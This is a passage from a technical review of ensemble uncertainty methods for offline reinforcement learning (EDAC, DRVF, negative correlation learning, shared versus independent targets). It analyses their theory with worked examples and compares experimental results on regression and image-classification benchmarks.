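An and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assume that each gradient has length 1, and let 1 − ε be the cosine of the angle between the two least similar gradients. With d action dimensions, their Proposition 1 says that there is a direction in which

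Var(Qⱼ(s, a + kw)) ≤ (k²ε/d) × (N − 1)/N.

The proof is short:

- No pair has a cosine below 1 − ε, so the average gradient ḡ has a squared length of at least 1 − ε(N − 1)/N.
- The total variance, which is the sum of the variances in d perpendicular directions, equals 1 − ‖ḡ‖² for gradients of length 1. It is therefore at most ε(N − 1)/N.
- The smallest of d variances cannot exceed their average, which gives the bound.

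For example, with ten members, six action dimensions and a cosine of 0.9 between the least similar pair of gradients, the variance in at least one direction is at most 0.015k², which is a spread of 0.12k. If the gradients covered all directions evenly, the spread would be 0.41k everywhere.

An and colleagues had reason to suspect this problem. On the hopper-medium dataset, where their plain ensemble needed hundreds of networks, scores were lower when the two least similar gradients were more closely aligned. Part of this relation may arise because they varied the number of networks. A larger ensemble has more pairs, so its least similar pair tends to be less similar for that reason alone.

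The bound suggests maximising the variance in the worst direction, which is the smallest eigenvalue of V. Computing it takes an iterative procedure, and differentiating through all the iterations is expensive. An and colleagues maximise the total variance instead. Since this equals 1 − ‖ḡ‖², it is enough to make the average gradient short, or equivalently to make the cosines between gradients small. The resulting method, ensemble-diversified actor critic (EDAC), trains network i on the loss

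(Qᵢ(s, a) − y)² + (η/(N − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} gᵢ·gⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different networks. The target is a shared minimum target,

y = r + γ [minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − β log π(a′|s′)],

in which r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and the policy π chooses a′. The term with β rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The penalty applies at the recorded states and actions, and its cost grows only linearly with N because the sum of all the gradients is enough to compute it.

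The total variance and the smallest eigenvalue can come apart, as an example with two action dimensions shows. Let three gradients point 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

The three unit gradients sum to zero, so their total variance is 1, the maximum. The variance is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2 along the horizontal axis and (0 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 1/2 along the vertical axis. The covariance is zero, so the Q-values at distance k have a variance of k²/2 in every direction, as An and colleagues want.

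The two gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also sum to zero and have a total variance of 1, but the variance is k² along the horizontal axis and zero along the vertical axis. If the agent moves the action vertically, the two members agree to first order and the minimum contains no penalty. The policy can then exploit any overestimate in that direction.

An and colleagues defend the substitution in an appendix, arguing that minimising the cosines makes the gradients uniformly distributed over the unit sphere. A uniform distribution has a variance of 1/d in every direction, and 1/d is the largest value the smallest eigenvalue can take for any distribution of unit vectors. They conclude that V approaches this ideal as the number of networks goes to infinity.

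A large number of networks does not guarantee this conclusion, because the penalty is at its minimum whenever the gradients sum to zero, and uniform gradients are only one way to achieve that. A thousand gradients, half pointing one way and half the opposite way, also minimise the penalty but leave no variance in any perpendicular direction. Three unit vectors that sum to zero lie in one plane, so three networks at the minimum cannot cover a three-dimensional action space.

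Random starting weights make such extreme arrangements unlikely in a large ensemble, but the penalty does little to correct an uneven start. If the gradients could move freely, each would move directly away from their average, so disagreement that starts mostly in one plane would tend to stay there. For example, two gradients that start 10 degrees apart would turn in their common plane until they were opposite.

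The ensemble can also have first-order variance in at most N − 1 action directions, because the differences between N gradients and their average span no more than that. An and colleagues used 20 networks to train a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom to handle a pen. If the action has one component for each degree of freedom, at least five directions have no first-order variance, however the networks are trained. The defence therefore relies on having many networks, although EDAC is meant to reduce the number needed.

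The assumption that gradients have length 1 also matters, because real gradients vary in length and the spread at distance k is proportional to that length. The cosines depend only on direction, so the penalty does not determine how large the spread becomes. For instance, near an action that every member rates as the best, all the gradients are close to zero, and they can point in opposite directions while the Q-values hardly differ.

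EDAC has a clear advantage over rewarding disagreement directly at the recorded actions, since ensemble members can agree on an action's value while having different slopes there. An and colleagues tested the direct alternative on walker2d-expert, a dataset from a simulated walking robot, by adding a bonus for the variance of the Q-values at recorded actions. They used the same number of networks as for EDAC.

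| Method | Spread, recorded actions | Spread, random actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus, strength 100 | 5.3 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Variance bonus, strength 200 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 1.4 |
| EDAC | 1.2 | 10.5 | 8.8 |

With a strength of 50, the Q-values grew until they overflowed. The bonus at 200 produced more spread than EDAC for both kinds of action, but it hardly separated the two kinds, and the agents that used it failed at the task. These results come from one dataset, but one would expect this pattern from a bonus that acts exactly where the members should agree.

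### A bonus on the spread at the policy's actions

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, also reward disagreement between Q-values directly, but at the actions the learned policy chooses. Their method, DRVF, combines this bonus with a small ensemble of networks that are each partly Bayesian.

The hidden layers of each network turn a state s and action a into a list of features ψ(s, a), and the last layer multiplies them by weights w to give Q = ψᵀw. Only the last layer is random. Its weights follow a normal distribution q, with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and no correlations. To draw a posterior sample, the algorithm adds normal noise to each mean weight, using that weight's standard deviation. With n samples from each of M networks, it computes the spread for any state and action from nM Q-values.

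The training of q follows variational inference, which looks for the distribution closest to the posterior within a simple family. It maximises the evidence lower bound,

E_q[log P(data | w)] − KL(q‖P(w)),

where P(w) is the prior, here a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the KL divergence keeps q close to the prior where the data say little.

The full loss for network j is then

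η_q E[(Qⱼ(s, a) − y)² + KL(qⱼ‖P(w))] − η_ood E[Std(Q(s, a_π))].

The first expectation is over the recorded steps. In the second, s comes from the dataset and a_π from the learned policy, and Std is the standard deviation of the sampled Q-values. The target y has the same form as in EDAC, with the minimum taken over all nM samples. The policy also maximises the minimum Q-value over the samples.

Yu and colleagues apply the bonus to the policy's actions because overestimates enter through the Bellman target, which uses the value of the policy's next action. The loss contains no check that these actions are unseen. If the policy has learned to stay close to the recorded actions, the bonus acts on well-covered actions and works against the fit.

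The two coefficients are set separately for each dataset. The ratio η_ood/η_q varies by a factor of 500, from 0.02 on three of the halfcheetah datasets to 10 on three tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze.

### What the theorem about linear models establishes

Yu and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for DRVF. Their Theorem 1 concerns the Bayesian last layer, and a separate proposition concerns the bonus.

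Theorem 1 assumes that Q-values are linear in known features, that the targets have normal noise with variance 1, and that the prior on w is normal. The exact posterior is then also normal, and the spread for a state and action is

√(ψᵀΛ⁻¹ψ), where Λ = Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the recorded steps, and λ is the precision (one over the variance) of the prior. Earlier theoretical work on offline reinforcement learning uses the same expression as the width of a confidence interval, so subtracting the posterior spread as a penalty has a known justification.

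Suppose the well-covered action B has features (1, 0) and appears 99 times in the data, while the unseen action A has features (0, 1). With λ = 1, Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the spread is 1/√100 = 0.1 for B and 1 for A. Another 99 observations of B would lower its spread to about 0.07 and leave A's at 1.

The proof uses only Bayes' rule and the linear model, not the bonus, so it supports an ensemble of Bayesian last layers as much as it supports DRVF.

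The theorem differs from the algorithm in three ways. The first is the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues state that the spread alone bounds the error in a Bellman update with high probability, but their proof multiplies the spread by a factor proportional to T√d, where T is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features. For 1,000 steps and 256 features, T√d is 16,000. Taking the minimum of ten samples subtracts only about 1.56 spreads, by the formula in the first section. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the penalty that DRVF applies, though a penalty of thousands of spreads would be far too cautious to use.

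The printed loss also weights the prior differently from the evidence lower bound. The bound sums the errors over all recorded steps, so the data count for more as the dataset grows. The printed loss averages the errors and then adds the whole KL divergence, which gives the data the weight of two observations, however many there are. For a dataset that contains only action B, the spread for B would settle at 1/√3 = 0.58, whether there were 99 recorded steps or a million. Unless the code rescales the KL term, minimising the loss does not lead to the posterior in Theorem 1, even without the bonus.

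The last difference is that the theorem treats the targets as fixed numbers. The resulting spread covers the uncertainty in fitting those numbers, but not the uncertainty about the later Q-values used to compute them. A shared minimum target removes the ensemble members' disagreement about those Q-values, as Ghasemipour and colleagues argued. *VIPeR* (2023) repeats their criticism and proposes updating each random value function independently, then taking the minimum over the ensemble as the cautious value. Yu and colleagues use independent targets in their maze tasks, but their general algorithm uses a shared target.

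### Does the bonus recover the posterior?

Yu and colleagues also claim that training with the bonus "can obtain the true Bayesian posterior". In the April 2024 version of their paper, they link the bonus to the kernel density force of D'Angelo and Fortuin, which pushes members away from crowded regions. Training would approximate the gradient flow towards the posterior if the gradient of the spread were proportional to that force, but the link fails at several points.

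Their Lemma 1 starts by treating the standard deviation as proportional to the variance, but it is the square root of the variance. Doubling all distances between samples therefore doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. The gradients of the two quantities have the same direction but different magnitudes.

The lemma then rewrites the variance using the kernel from the previous section, applied to Q-values. The logarithm of this kernel is −(Q − Q′)²/h, so the variance is proportional to

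−Σᵢⱼ log k(Qᵢ, Qⱼ).

This identity is correct, but the lemma has a sum of logarithms where the density force requires the logarithm of a sum. The estimated density at Qᵢ is an average of kernels, so its logarithm is log Σⱼ k(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) plus a constant. When two samples are far apart, their kernel is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum inside this logarithm, but in the lemma's sum of logarithms the same pair contributes a very large negative number and dominates the result.

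With two samples and h = 1, one can compute the push on each sample directly.

| Distance between samples | Density force | Gradient of the variance | Gradient of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The density force nearly disappears once the samples are spread out. The bonus in DRVF pushes samples apart with the same force at any distance, so they settle only where the Bellman error or the prior balances that force.

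With more than two samples, the bonus pushes each one away from the mean rather than away from its neighbours. For example, the Q-values −1, −1, 1 and 1 have the same standard deviation as −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so both sets receive the same bonus, although the first contains only two distinct values. The bonus keeps the whole set from collapsing to a point but doesn't stop samples from merging into two groups, whereas a kernel would penalise the duplicates.

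A more basic objection is that the bonus would count repulsion twice even if it had the right shape. In the proof, the Bellman error and the KL divergence play the role of log p, which pulls towards probable values, and the bonus supplies the repulsion. But the KL divergence already supplies repulsion through its log q term, as in the derivation of SVGD. In a linear model with independent weights, the evidence lower bound is at its maximum exactly when q is the posterior, so the right amount of repulsion is present before the bonus is added.

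The example with actions A and B shows by how much. Let c be the coefficient of the bonus, relative to the correct evidence lower bound with all the errors summed. If the policy always chooses A, the terms that depend on A's spread σ are σ²/2 − ln σ − cσ. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ − 1/σ = c. If the policy always chooses B, the 99 observations also contribute, and the condition becomes 100σ − 1/σ = c.

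| Coefficient c | Spread for A, unseen | Spread for B, 99 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact posterior) | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 10.10 | 0.162 |

Any positive c makes both spreads too large, so the claim about the true posterior is wrong even in the setting where Theorem 1 holds. The inflation is negligible at the smallest ratio Yu and colleagues used, but about tenfold for the unseen action at the largest.

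The best argument for the bonus, also visible in the table, is that it widens the spread for A by a much larger factor than the spread for B, because data constrain B's value and only the prior constrains A's. A cautious agent may benefit from that contrast even if the spreads are not posterior standard deviations. The variance bonus that An and colleagues tested produced little of this contrast, since it raised the spread for recorded actions almost as much as for random ones.

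One could also defend the bonus as a correction for approximations that make the spread too small. DRVF stores no correlations between weights. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the best distribution without correlations gives each only 19% of its correct variance. The hidden layers have no distribution, so each network's distribution omits uncertainty about its features. Extra spread might bring the total closer to its correct value, but the coefficient would then have to be based on an estimate of the shortfall.

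The KL term spreads the samples within each network, but only the bonus pushes the M networks away from each other, so the ensemble does need a repulsive force. However, a constant push gives the wrong spread. Suppose two members without random last layers are at x and −x, on a normal target with variance s². The pull towards the centre is x/s² and the push is c/2, so they settle at a spread of cs²/2, which is proportional to the variance, while the correct spread is s. With c = 2, the unseen action A gets its correct spread of 1, but B gets 0.01 instead of 0.1. Raising c to 20 corrects B but makes the spread for A ten times too large.

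## Theory: what added spread costs in accuracy

Ensemble members that disagree about a value cannot all be right, so a repulsive term that widens the spread usually makes some of them less accurate. How much this harms the agent depends on how the agent combines the members' estimates. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but taking the minimum keeps the lowest member's error, which bootstrapping carries back to earlier states.

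### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation for ensembles that average their members. If t is the correct value for some input, then

(average − t)² = mean member error − spread²,

where the mean member error is the average of the members' squared errors. Krogh and Vedelsby call the squared spread the ambiguity. To derive the relation, split each member's error into its distance from the average and the average's distance from t, then square and average. The cross term vanishes because the distances from the average sum to zero.

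If the correct value of the unseen action A is 8, the five estimates (7, 9, 10, 11 and 13) have squared errors of 1, 1, 4, 9 and 25, so the mean member error is 8. The squared spread is 4, and the average estimate of 10 has a squared error of 8 − 4 = 4.

Krogh and Vedelsby write "We want the networks to disagree!", but on the condition that the members' own errors do not increase, which is hard to satisfy. If repulsion moves the outer two estimates from 7 and 13 to 5 and 15, the squared spread rises from 4 to 10.4, but the mean member error also rises by 6.4, to 14.4. The average is still 10 and its squared error is still 4. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, show that the same quantity appears in the expected values of both the spread and the mean member error, so one cannot in general maximise the spread without affecting the rest of the error.

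Krogh and Vedelsby added spread by withholding different examples from each of five networks as they learned a square wave. Withholding 40 of the 200 examples gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups, the error could rise or fall.

The left side of the relation cannot be negative, so the members' mean squared error is at least the squared spread. If the members have a spread of 2, their root-mean-square error is at least 2, whatever the correct value is. For an unseen action, they may well have been that far off already. For the well-covered action B, whose spread was 0.14, a spread of 2 would mean discarding most of what the members had learned from the data.

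### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao developed a method that trains all the members together and penalises each one for erring in the same direction as the others. They describe it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). The penalty was originally a heuristic, but Brown and colleagues show that its gradient is proportional to that of

mean member error − λ × spread² = (average − t)² + (1 − λ) × spread²,

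where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The right side follows from the ambiguity decomposition. When λ is 0, each member trains on its own error. When λ is 1, the spread drops out and only the average has to be right. For a target of 10, two members at 0 and 20 would then be as good as two members at 10.

Setting λ = 1 therefore trains the ensemble as a single large network. According to *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles*, the method tends to overfit noisy data because this network has no regularisation.

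Below that point, the method can work well. When Brown and colleagues used twelve small networks to predict a chemical property of drug-like molecules, a penalty equivalent to λ ≈ 0.92 lowered the test error from 0.77 to 0.59. On a house-price dataset, two other standard ensemble methods did better. The gains shrank as the individual networks grew. This is discouraging for Q-ensembles, whose networks usually have hundreds of hidden units per layer, while the networks in these tests had at most twelve.

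Too large a λ makes training diverge. Brown and colleagues found that test error fell almost steadily as λ rose, then climbed rapidly once the weights became excessively large. They proved that no minimum exists for λ above M/(M − 1), where M is the number of members. This bound comes from changing one member while the others are held fixed. If all members can change freely at the same input, the formula above has no minimum for any λ above 1.

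### Why the minimum is different

The ambiguity decomposition requires fixed weights that sum to one. Taking the minimum puts all the weight on whichever member has the lowest estimate, so widening the spread changes the combined estimate even if the members' average stays the same.

Suppose the correct value of A is 10 and its five estimates average 10. The minimum is 7, so its squared error is 9, more than the members' mean squared error of 4. The average's squared error can never exceed that mean. If every member's distance from 10 doubles, the minimum falls to 4 and its squared error rises to 36, while the average stays exactly right.

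Spread makes the ensemble minimum more accurate only by offsetting an overestimate. Suppose the average is too high by b and the minimum lies kσ below it, where σ is the spread and k depends on the number of members. Taking the minimum instead of the average then changes the error from b to b − kσ, which is smaller in magnitude only if kσ is less than 2b. For an offline agent, b is often positive because the policy favours overestimated actions. But a repulsive term that acts everywhere also lowers estimates that were already correct.

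### The cost at one state and action

A hand calculation, rather than a published result, shows how much spread a bonus produces. Suppose the members can take any values at one state and action. The training targets there have mean μ and variance v, and the loss is the mean member error minus η times the spread. If the members have mean m and spread σ, the loss is

v + (m − μ)² + σ² − ησ.

The loss is lowest when the members' average m equals the correct value μ and their spread σ is η/2. The mean member error is then η²/4 higher than without the bonus. With η = 0.2, the spread is 0.1 and the added error is 0.01.

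The members settle at this spread, η/2, regardless of the noise v in the targets or the number of observations.

In a full dataset, the bonus and the error usually have different weights at each point. Yu and colleagues, for instance, compute the error at recorded actions and the bonus at actions from the policy. If a fraction p of the data and a fraction q of the policy's choices fall on the point, the terms that depend on σ are pσ² − ηqσ, and the spread becomes

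σ = ηq / (2p).

A Bayesian with almost no prior information would instead have a spread of √(v/n) after n observations. The table compares the two spreads for η = 0.2, v = 1 and a dataset of 10,000 steps.

| Observations n | Share of data p | Share of policy's choices q | Spread from the bonus | Bayesian spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
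| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

The bonus produces a spread that depends on how far the policy departs from the data, not on how much information the data contain. If the policy chooses actions exactly as often as they appear in the data, the spread is 0.1 everywhere, even for an action observed only once. If the policy starts to choose a well-covered action ten times as often, the spread there grows tenfold, although the data on that action have not changed.

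Any warning this gives a cautious agent about actions that its policy overuses may be temporary. A wider spread lowers an action's cautious value, so the policy may abandon the action. Then q falls, the bonus weakens and the action can look attractive again. This is a problem for the defence that a cautious agent mainly needs such warnings.

If the bonus is on the variance instead, the terms in the loss that depend on σ are (p − ηq)σ². When η is below p/q, the best spread is zero and the bonus only slows the members' convergence. When η is above p/q, a larger spread always lowers the loss, so there is no finite solution. An unseen action has p = 0, so any positive η favours unlimited spread there unless a prior or the network's structure limits it.

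### How the cost compounds

Bootstrapping can turn an added error of 0.01 into a large one. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. Ten members have a spread of 0.1 in every state, and all train on a shared minimum target. The expected minimum is 1.56 spreads, or 0.156, below the mean.

Let D be the amount by which the mean Q-value ends up too low. The next state's mean is also too low by D, and the minimum removes another 0.156, so

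D = 0.99 × (D + 0.156),

which gives D = 15.4. The members agree to within a few tenths that the value is about 85, when it is really 100. The squared error of their average is about 240, compared with the 0.01 that the bonus added at each point.

The size of the drop depends strongly on the discount factor, and less on the number of members:

| Discount factor | 2 members | 10 members | 64 members |
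|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 5.9 | 15.4 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 60 | 156 | 234 |

If every action's value falls by 15.4, the agent still makes the same choices. The drop matters when it affects some options more than others. For example, suppose each step gives a reward of 0.1 and the agent can end the episode at any time for a value of 0. Continuing forever is worth 10, but its value under the shared minimum target would be −5.4, so the agent would stop immediately.

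The calculation assumes the same spread everywhere. If only one step on the route has a spread of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.156. Compounding is therefore much more dangerous when a repulsive term acts at every step than when it affects a few rarely visited actions.

### Shared and independent targets

Independent targets seem to avoid this drop, because no target contains the minimum. Unlike shared targets, they take the spread only after the matrix B has carried the deviations back. Ghasemipour and colleagues give this matrix as

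B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …,

where C describes how strongly the target at one recorded step influences the estimate for the next action at another.

Some of these influences can be negative. For instance, the straight line through (0, y₀) and (1, y₁) predicts 2y₀ − y₁ at x = −1, so raising y₁ lowers the prediction there. Neural networks can extrapolate similarly.

Suppose the estimate for some action depends on two uncorrelated deviations, which have weights of 1 and −0.5 in B and spreads of 1 and 3.

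- With shared targets, the penalty is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Subtracting it raises the value estimate by 0.5.
- With independent targets, the penalty is √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8.

If the second weight were +0.5, the shared penalty would be 2.5 and the independent one would still be 1.8. Shared targets can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the signs in B. When all the weights are positive, the shared penalty is never smaller than the independent one.

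Independent targets never give a negative penalty, but they do not guarantee a pessimistic estimate, because they do not correct an overestimate that the members share. For example, if the members' mean is 12, their spread is 0.5 and the correct value is 10, the mean minus one spread is 11.5, which is 1.5 too high.

For an ordinary ensemble, deviations also compound more slowly with independent targets. Suppose that each step adds a deviation with a spread of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If a member's deviations at different steps are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the final spread is 0.1/√(1 − 0.99²) = 0.71. If each member errs in the same direction at every step, the final spread is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Subtracting 1.56 spreads lowers the value estimate by 1.1 in the first case and 15.6 in the second. The shared minimum also lowers it by 15.6 once the agent takes the minimum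 again to choose its action, so it in effect treats all the deviations as aligned.

A repulsive bonus removes much of this advantage by aligning the deviations. A member whose target uses a high estimate of the next state is already above the others, and the bonus pushes it further up. With independent targets and equal weights on the error and the bonus, the spread in a state is η/2 plus γ times the spread in the next state. For η = 0.2 it settles at 10 rather than 0.1. The members' mean stays correct, which is a benefit, but a lower confidence bound 1.56 spreads below the mean is as low as under the shared minimum.

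In a small problem, Ghasemipour and colleagues checked where independent targets place the spread when there is no repulsive term. The state is a position between −1 and 1, the policy always moves 0.1 to the right, and the reward lies at the right end. They removed all the data between −0.33 and 0.33. States to the right of this gap should have little uncertainty, because the policy never enters the gap from there. States to the left should have more, even though the data cover them well, because the policy must cross the gap to reach the reward.

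An ensemble of 64 networks with independent targets reproduced this pattern. The shared minimum also gave a reasonable lower bound, so its faults do not appear in every problem. The infinite-width theory was an imperfect guide here, because the spread of the networks it describes became very small as they grew wider. Wide networks retained the pattern under a different scaling of weights and learning rates that lets them keep learning features.

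The choice between shared and independent targets matters more on harder tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that shared targets failed completely on maze tasks where independent targets succeeded, although the two differ by only two lines of code. On simulated running robots, a shared minimum over 4 networks did as well as independent targets, but with 64 networks its scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets. Going from 4 to 64 networks moves the expected minimum from 1.06 to 2.35 spreads below the mean, so compounding is a plausible cause of the drop, but the experiment does not isolate it.

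### Ways to reduce the cost

One reply is to apply repulsion only at unseen actions, where the members have no data to contradict. This has a precedent in ordinary regression. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and *Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning* (Chen, Jiang and Yao, 2019) reports that applying the negative correlation penalty to unlabelled data improves performance.

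A network uses the same weights for seen and unseen actions, so adding spread at unseen actions can reduce accuracy at seen ones. Suppose all the data are for action B, the bonus applies only to action A, and half of each member's deviation at A carries over to B. With η = 0.2, the loss is (σ/2)² − 0.2σ, where σ is the spread at A. The loss is lowest at σ = 0.4, which gives B a spread of 0.2 and an added error of 0.04.

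If only a tenth of the deviation carries over, A's spread grows to 10, B's to 1, and the added error to 1. A weaker link increases the error in this example because the data then constrain A's spread less. A prior or an upper limit on the spread would prevent this.

Repulsion at unseen actions also lowers the targets for recorded actions whenever the policy's next action is unseen. An offline agent needs some of that caution. Ideally, the policy then switches to actions better covered by the data and the drop is temporary, but if it has no good alternative, the values stay low.

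Another option is to anneal the coefficient, reducing it gradually to zero during training. In the one-point calculation the spread at a recorded action is η/2, so it also falls to zero. At unseen actions nothing directly pulls the members back together, and they might keep their early disagreement. Weight decay, shared weights and any collapse later in training work against this. With a shared minimum target and a discount factor of 0.99, recovering the lost value would also take on the order of a hundred rounds of updates.

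Instead of annealing η to zero, one could choose it to match the Bayesian spread. At a point with n observations, η must then be 2√(v/n), which is 0.2 for 100 observations and 0.02 for 10,000 when v is 1. Setting η separately for every action requires a count of similar observations, and an agent with reliable counts could calculate its uncertainty without an ensemble.

The most direct way to protect accuracy is to repel members only in directions that the data do not constrain. For example, if every recorded action in a linear model with two features has features (1, 0), members can differ by any amount in the second weight without changing any recorded Q-value. The ensemble-diversified actor critic of An and colleagues similarly spreads the slopes of the Q-values at recorded actions but not the Q-values themselves.

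Ensemble members can differ in slope without losing accuracy only if there are no other data nearby. If a similar state has another recorded action 0.1 away, two members with slopes of 1 and −1 that agree at the first action will differ by 0.2 at the second. This adds 0.01 to their mean squared error there, so fitting the data pulls the slopes together. The data don't limit the spread in directions they leave unconstrained, so the penalty in the minimum target there depends on the repulsive term, the starting weights and any prior.

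## Experiments where the right uncertainty is known

Checking an ensemble's spread directly requires knowing what the spread should be. For small problems, a slow but reliable sampler can supply the posterior. For larger problems, researchers label some test inputs as unfamiliar and check that the ensemble is less certain about them. Most of these tests of repulsive terms use ordinary regression or image classification, where the training targets are fixed, so they do not cover bootstrapping.

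### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The usual reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws posterior samples by simulating motion. It treats the weights of one network as the position of a ball on a landscape of height −log p, where p is the posterior density, so probable weights lie in the valleys. In each round, HMC gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a while and proposes the end point as the next sample. An accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulated path. Over a long run, the share of samples in each region approaches that region's posterior probability.

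Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for most large networks, and the posterior it samples from depends on the prior. An ensemble that matches its samples has the correct uncertainty for that prior, but the prior could still be a poor one.

D'Angelo and Fortuin used HMC as the reference in a one-dimensional regression test with a gap between two clusters of data. Many curves pass through both clusters but differ in the gap, so the HMC uncertainty band widens there. The ordinary ensemble and the ensembles with weight-space repulsion failed to capture this uncertainty. With function-space repulsion, both SVGD and the density-estimate update produced uncertainty bands very close to HMC's.

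D'Angelo and colleagues found the same with SVGD and tried two more variants that repel outputs. One uses their hybrid of weight-space and function-space kernels. The other averages gradients according to the similarity of the outputs, but converts each gradient with the Jacobian of the member it came from. Both recovered the uncertainty in the gap, so on this task the choice of what to repel mattered more than how the gradients were averaged.

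The two papers assess closeness to HMC by inspecting plots, and their findings on function-space SVGD conflict for a classification task with two inputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin report that it was overconfident far from the data, while D'Angelo and colleagues report that its uncertainty rose there, as it should.

A gap between training inputs on a line is also an easy case. The repulsion acts on the training inputs on both sides of the gap, and ensemble members whose slopes differ slightly at the edge of a cluster will differ more in the middle of the gap. Unfamiliar images need not lie between familiar ones in this way.

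### Detecting unfamiliar images

D'Angelo and Fortuin also trained ensembles on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images. They then trained ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

Uncertainty was measured by entropy and by disagreement. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the members' average probability for each class. The disagreement is computed from the squared distances between each member's probabilities and that average. With two classes and two members, if each member is certain of a different class, the average is 50:50, the entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is high. If both members answer 50:50, the entropy is still 0.69 but the disagreement is zero. Entropy therefore rises both when members disagree and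 when they agree that an image is ambiguous.

The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Papers call it AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The repulsive ensembles below use the density-estimate update.

| Training data | Ensemble | Detection by entropy | Detection by disagreement | Accuracy |
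|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.975 | 91.1% |
| FashionMNIST | Weight-space repulsion | 0.960 | 0.970 | 91.2% |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space repulsion | 0.971 | 0.980 | 91.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Varied training settings, no repulsion | 0.968 | 0.981 | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.736 | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight-space repulsion | 0.838 | 0.735 | 85.9% |
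| CIFAR-10 | Function-space repulsion | 0.791 | 0.758 | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Varied training settings, no repulsion | 0.789 | 0.743 | 84.7% |

On FashionMNIST, function-space repulsion cut the share of pairs wrongly ranked by entropy from 4.2% to 2.9% without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised that share from 15.7% to 20.9% and reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The likely reason is that the members also became less certain about familiar photographs. Entropy was 2.24 times as high on house numbers as on test photographs for the ordinary ensemble, but only 1.97 times as high with function-space repulsion.

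Detection by disagreement improved slightly on both datasets. This is the more relevant result for value functions, because a Q-network outputs a single number rather than class probabilities, and the spread across an ensemble measures disagreement. Weight-space repulsion made detection by disagreement slightly worse on both datasets.

It is unclear whether the gains come from the kernel. An ensemble with no repulsive term, whose members had different training settings, did about as well on FashionMNIST and got about a third of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Its detection by entropy also worsened in the same way, so this may be a general effect of more varied members.

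D'Angelo and Fortuin also checked calibration, meaning whether a classifier that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. They used the expected calibration error, which is found by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Function-space repulsion did not consistently improve calibration. It lowered the error from 0.049 to 0.044 on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 0.012 to 0.015 on FashionMNIST.

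The image tests by D'Angelo and colleagues are similarly mixed. Their hybrid SVGD raised detection by disagreement on FashionMNIST from 0.977 to 0.985 when the kernel compared raw network outputs. On CIFAR-10, it raised detection by entropy from 0.854 to 0.861 when the kernel compared class probabilities. Neither version beat the ordinary ensemble on the other dataset. Function-space SVGD did badly on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.782, and its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 85.4% for the ordinary ensemble.

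Adding random noise to the updates had a larger effect. On CIFAR-10, it improved the ordering of uncertainties but made their size less accurate. Detection by entropy rose from 0.838 to 0.878 for weight-space SVGD and from 0.861 to 0.890 for the better hybrid, but the calibration error of both rose from about 0.07 to 0.22. Overconfidence alone can't produce an error that large at 87% accuracy, because confidence can't exceed 100%, so these ensembles must often have been underconfident.

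### Choosing the inputs for repulsion

Methods published after those 2021 results moved the repulsion to the networks' internal features or to the slopes of their outputs. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, kept it in function space but computed it on different inputs. They note that function-space repulsion often gives worse accuracy and uncertainty estimates than an ordinary ensemble, and they attribute this to the usual practice of computing it on training data.

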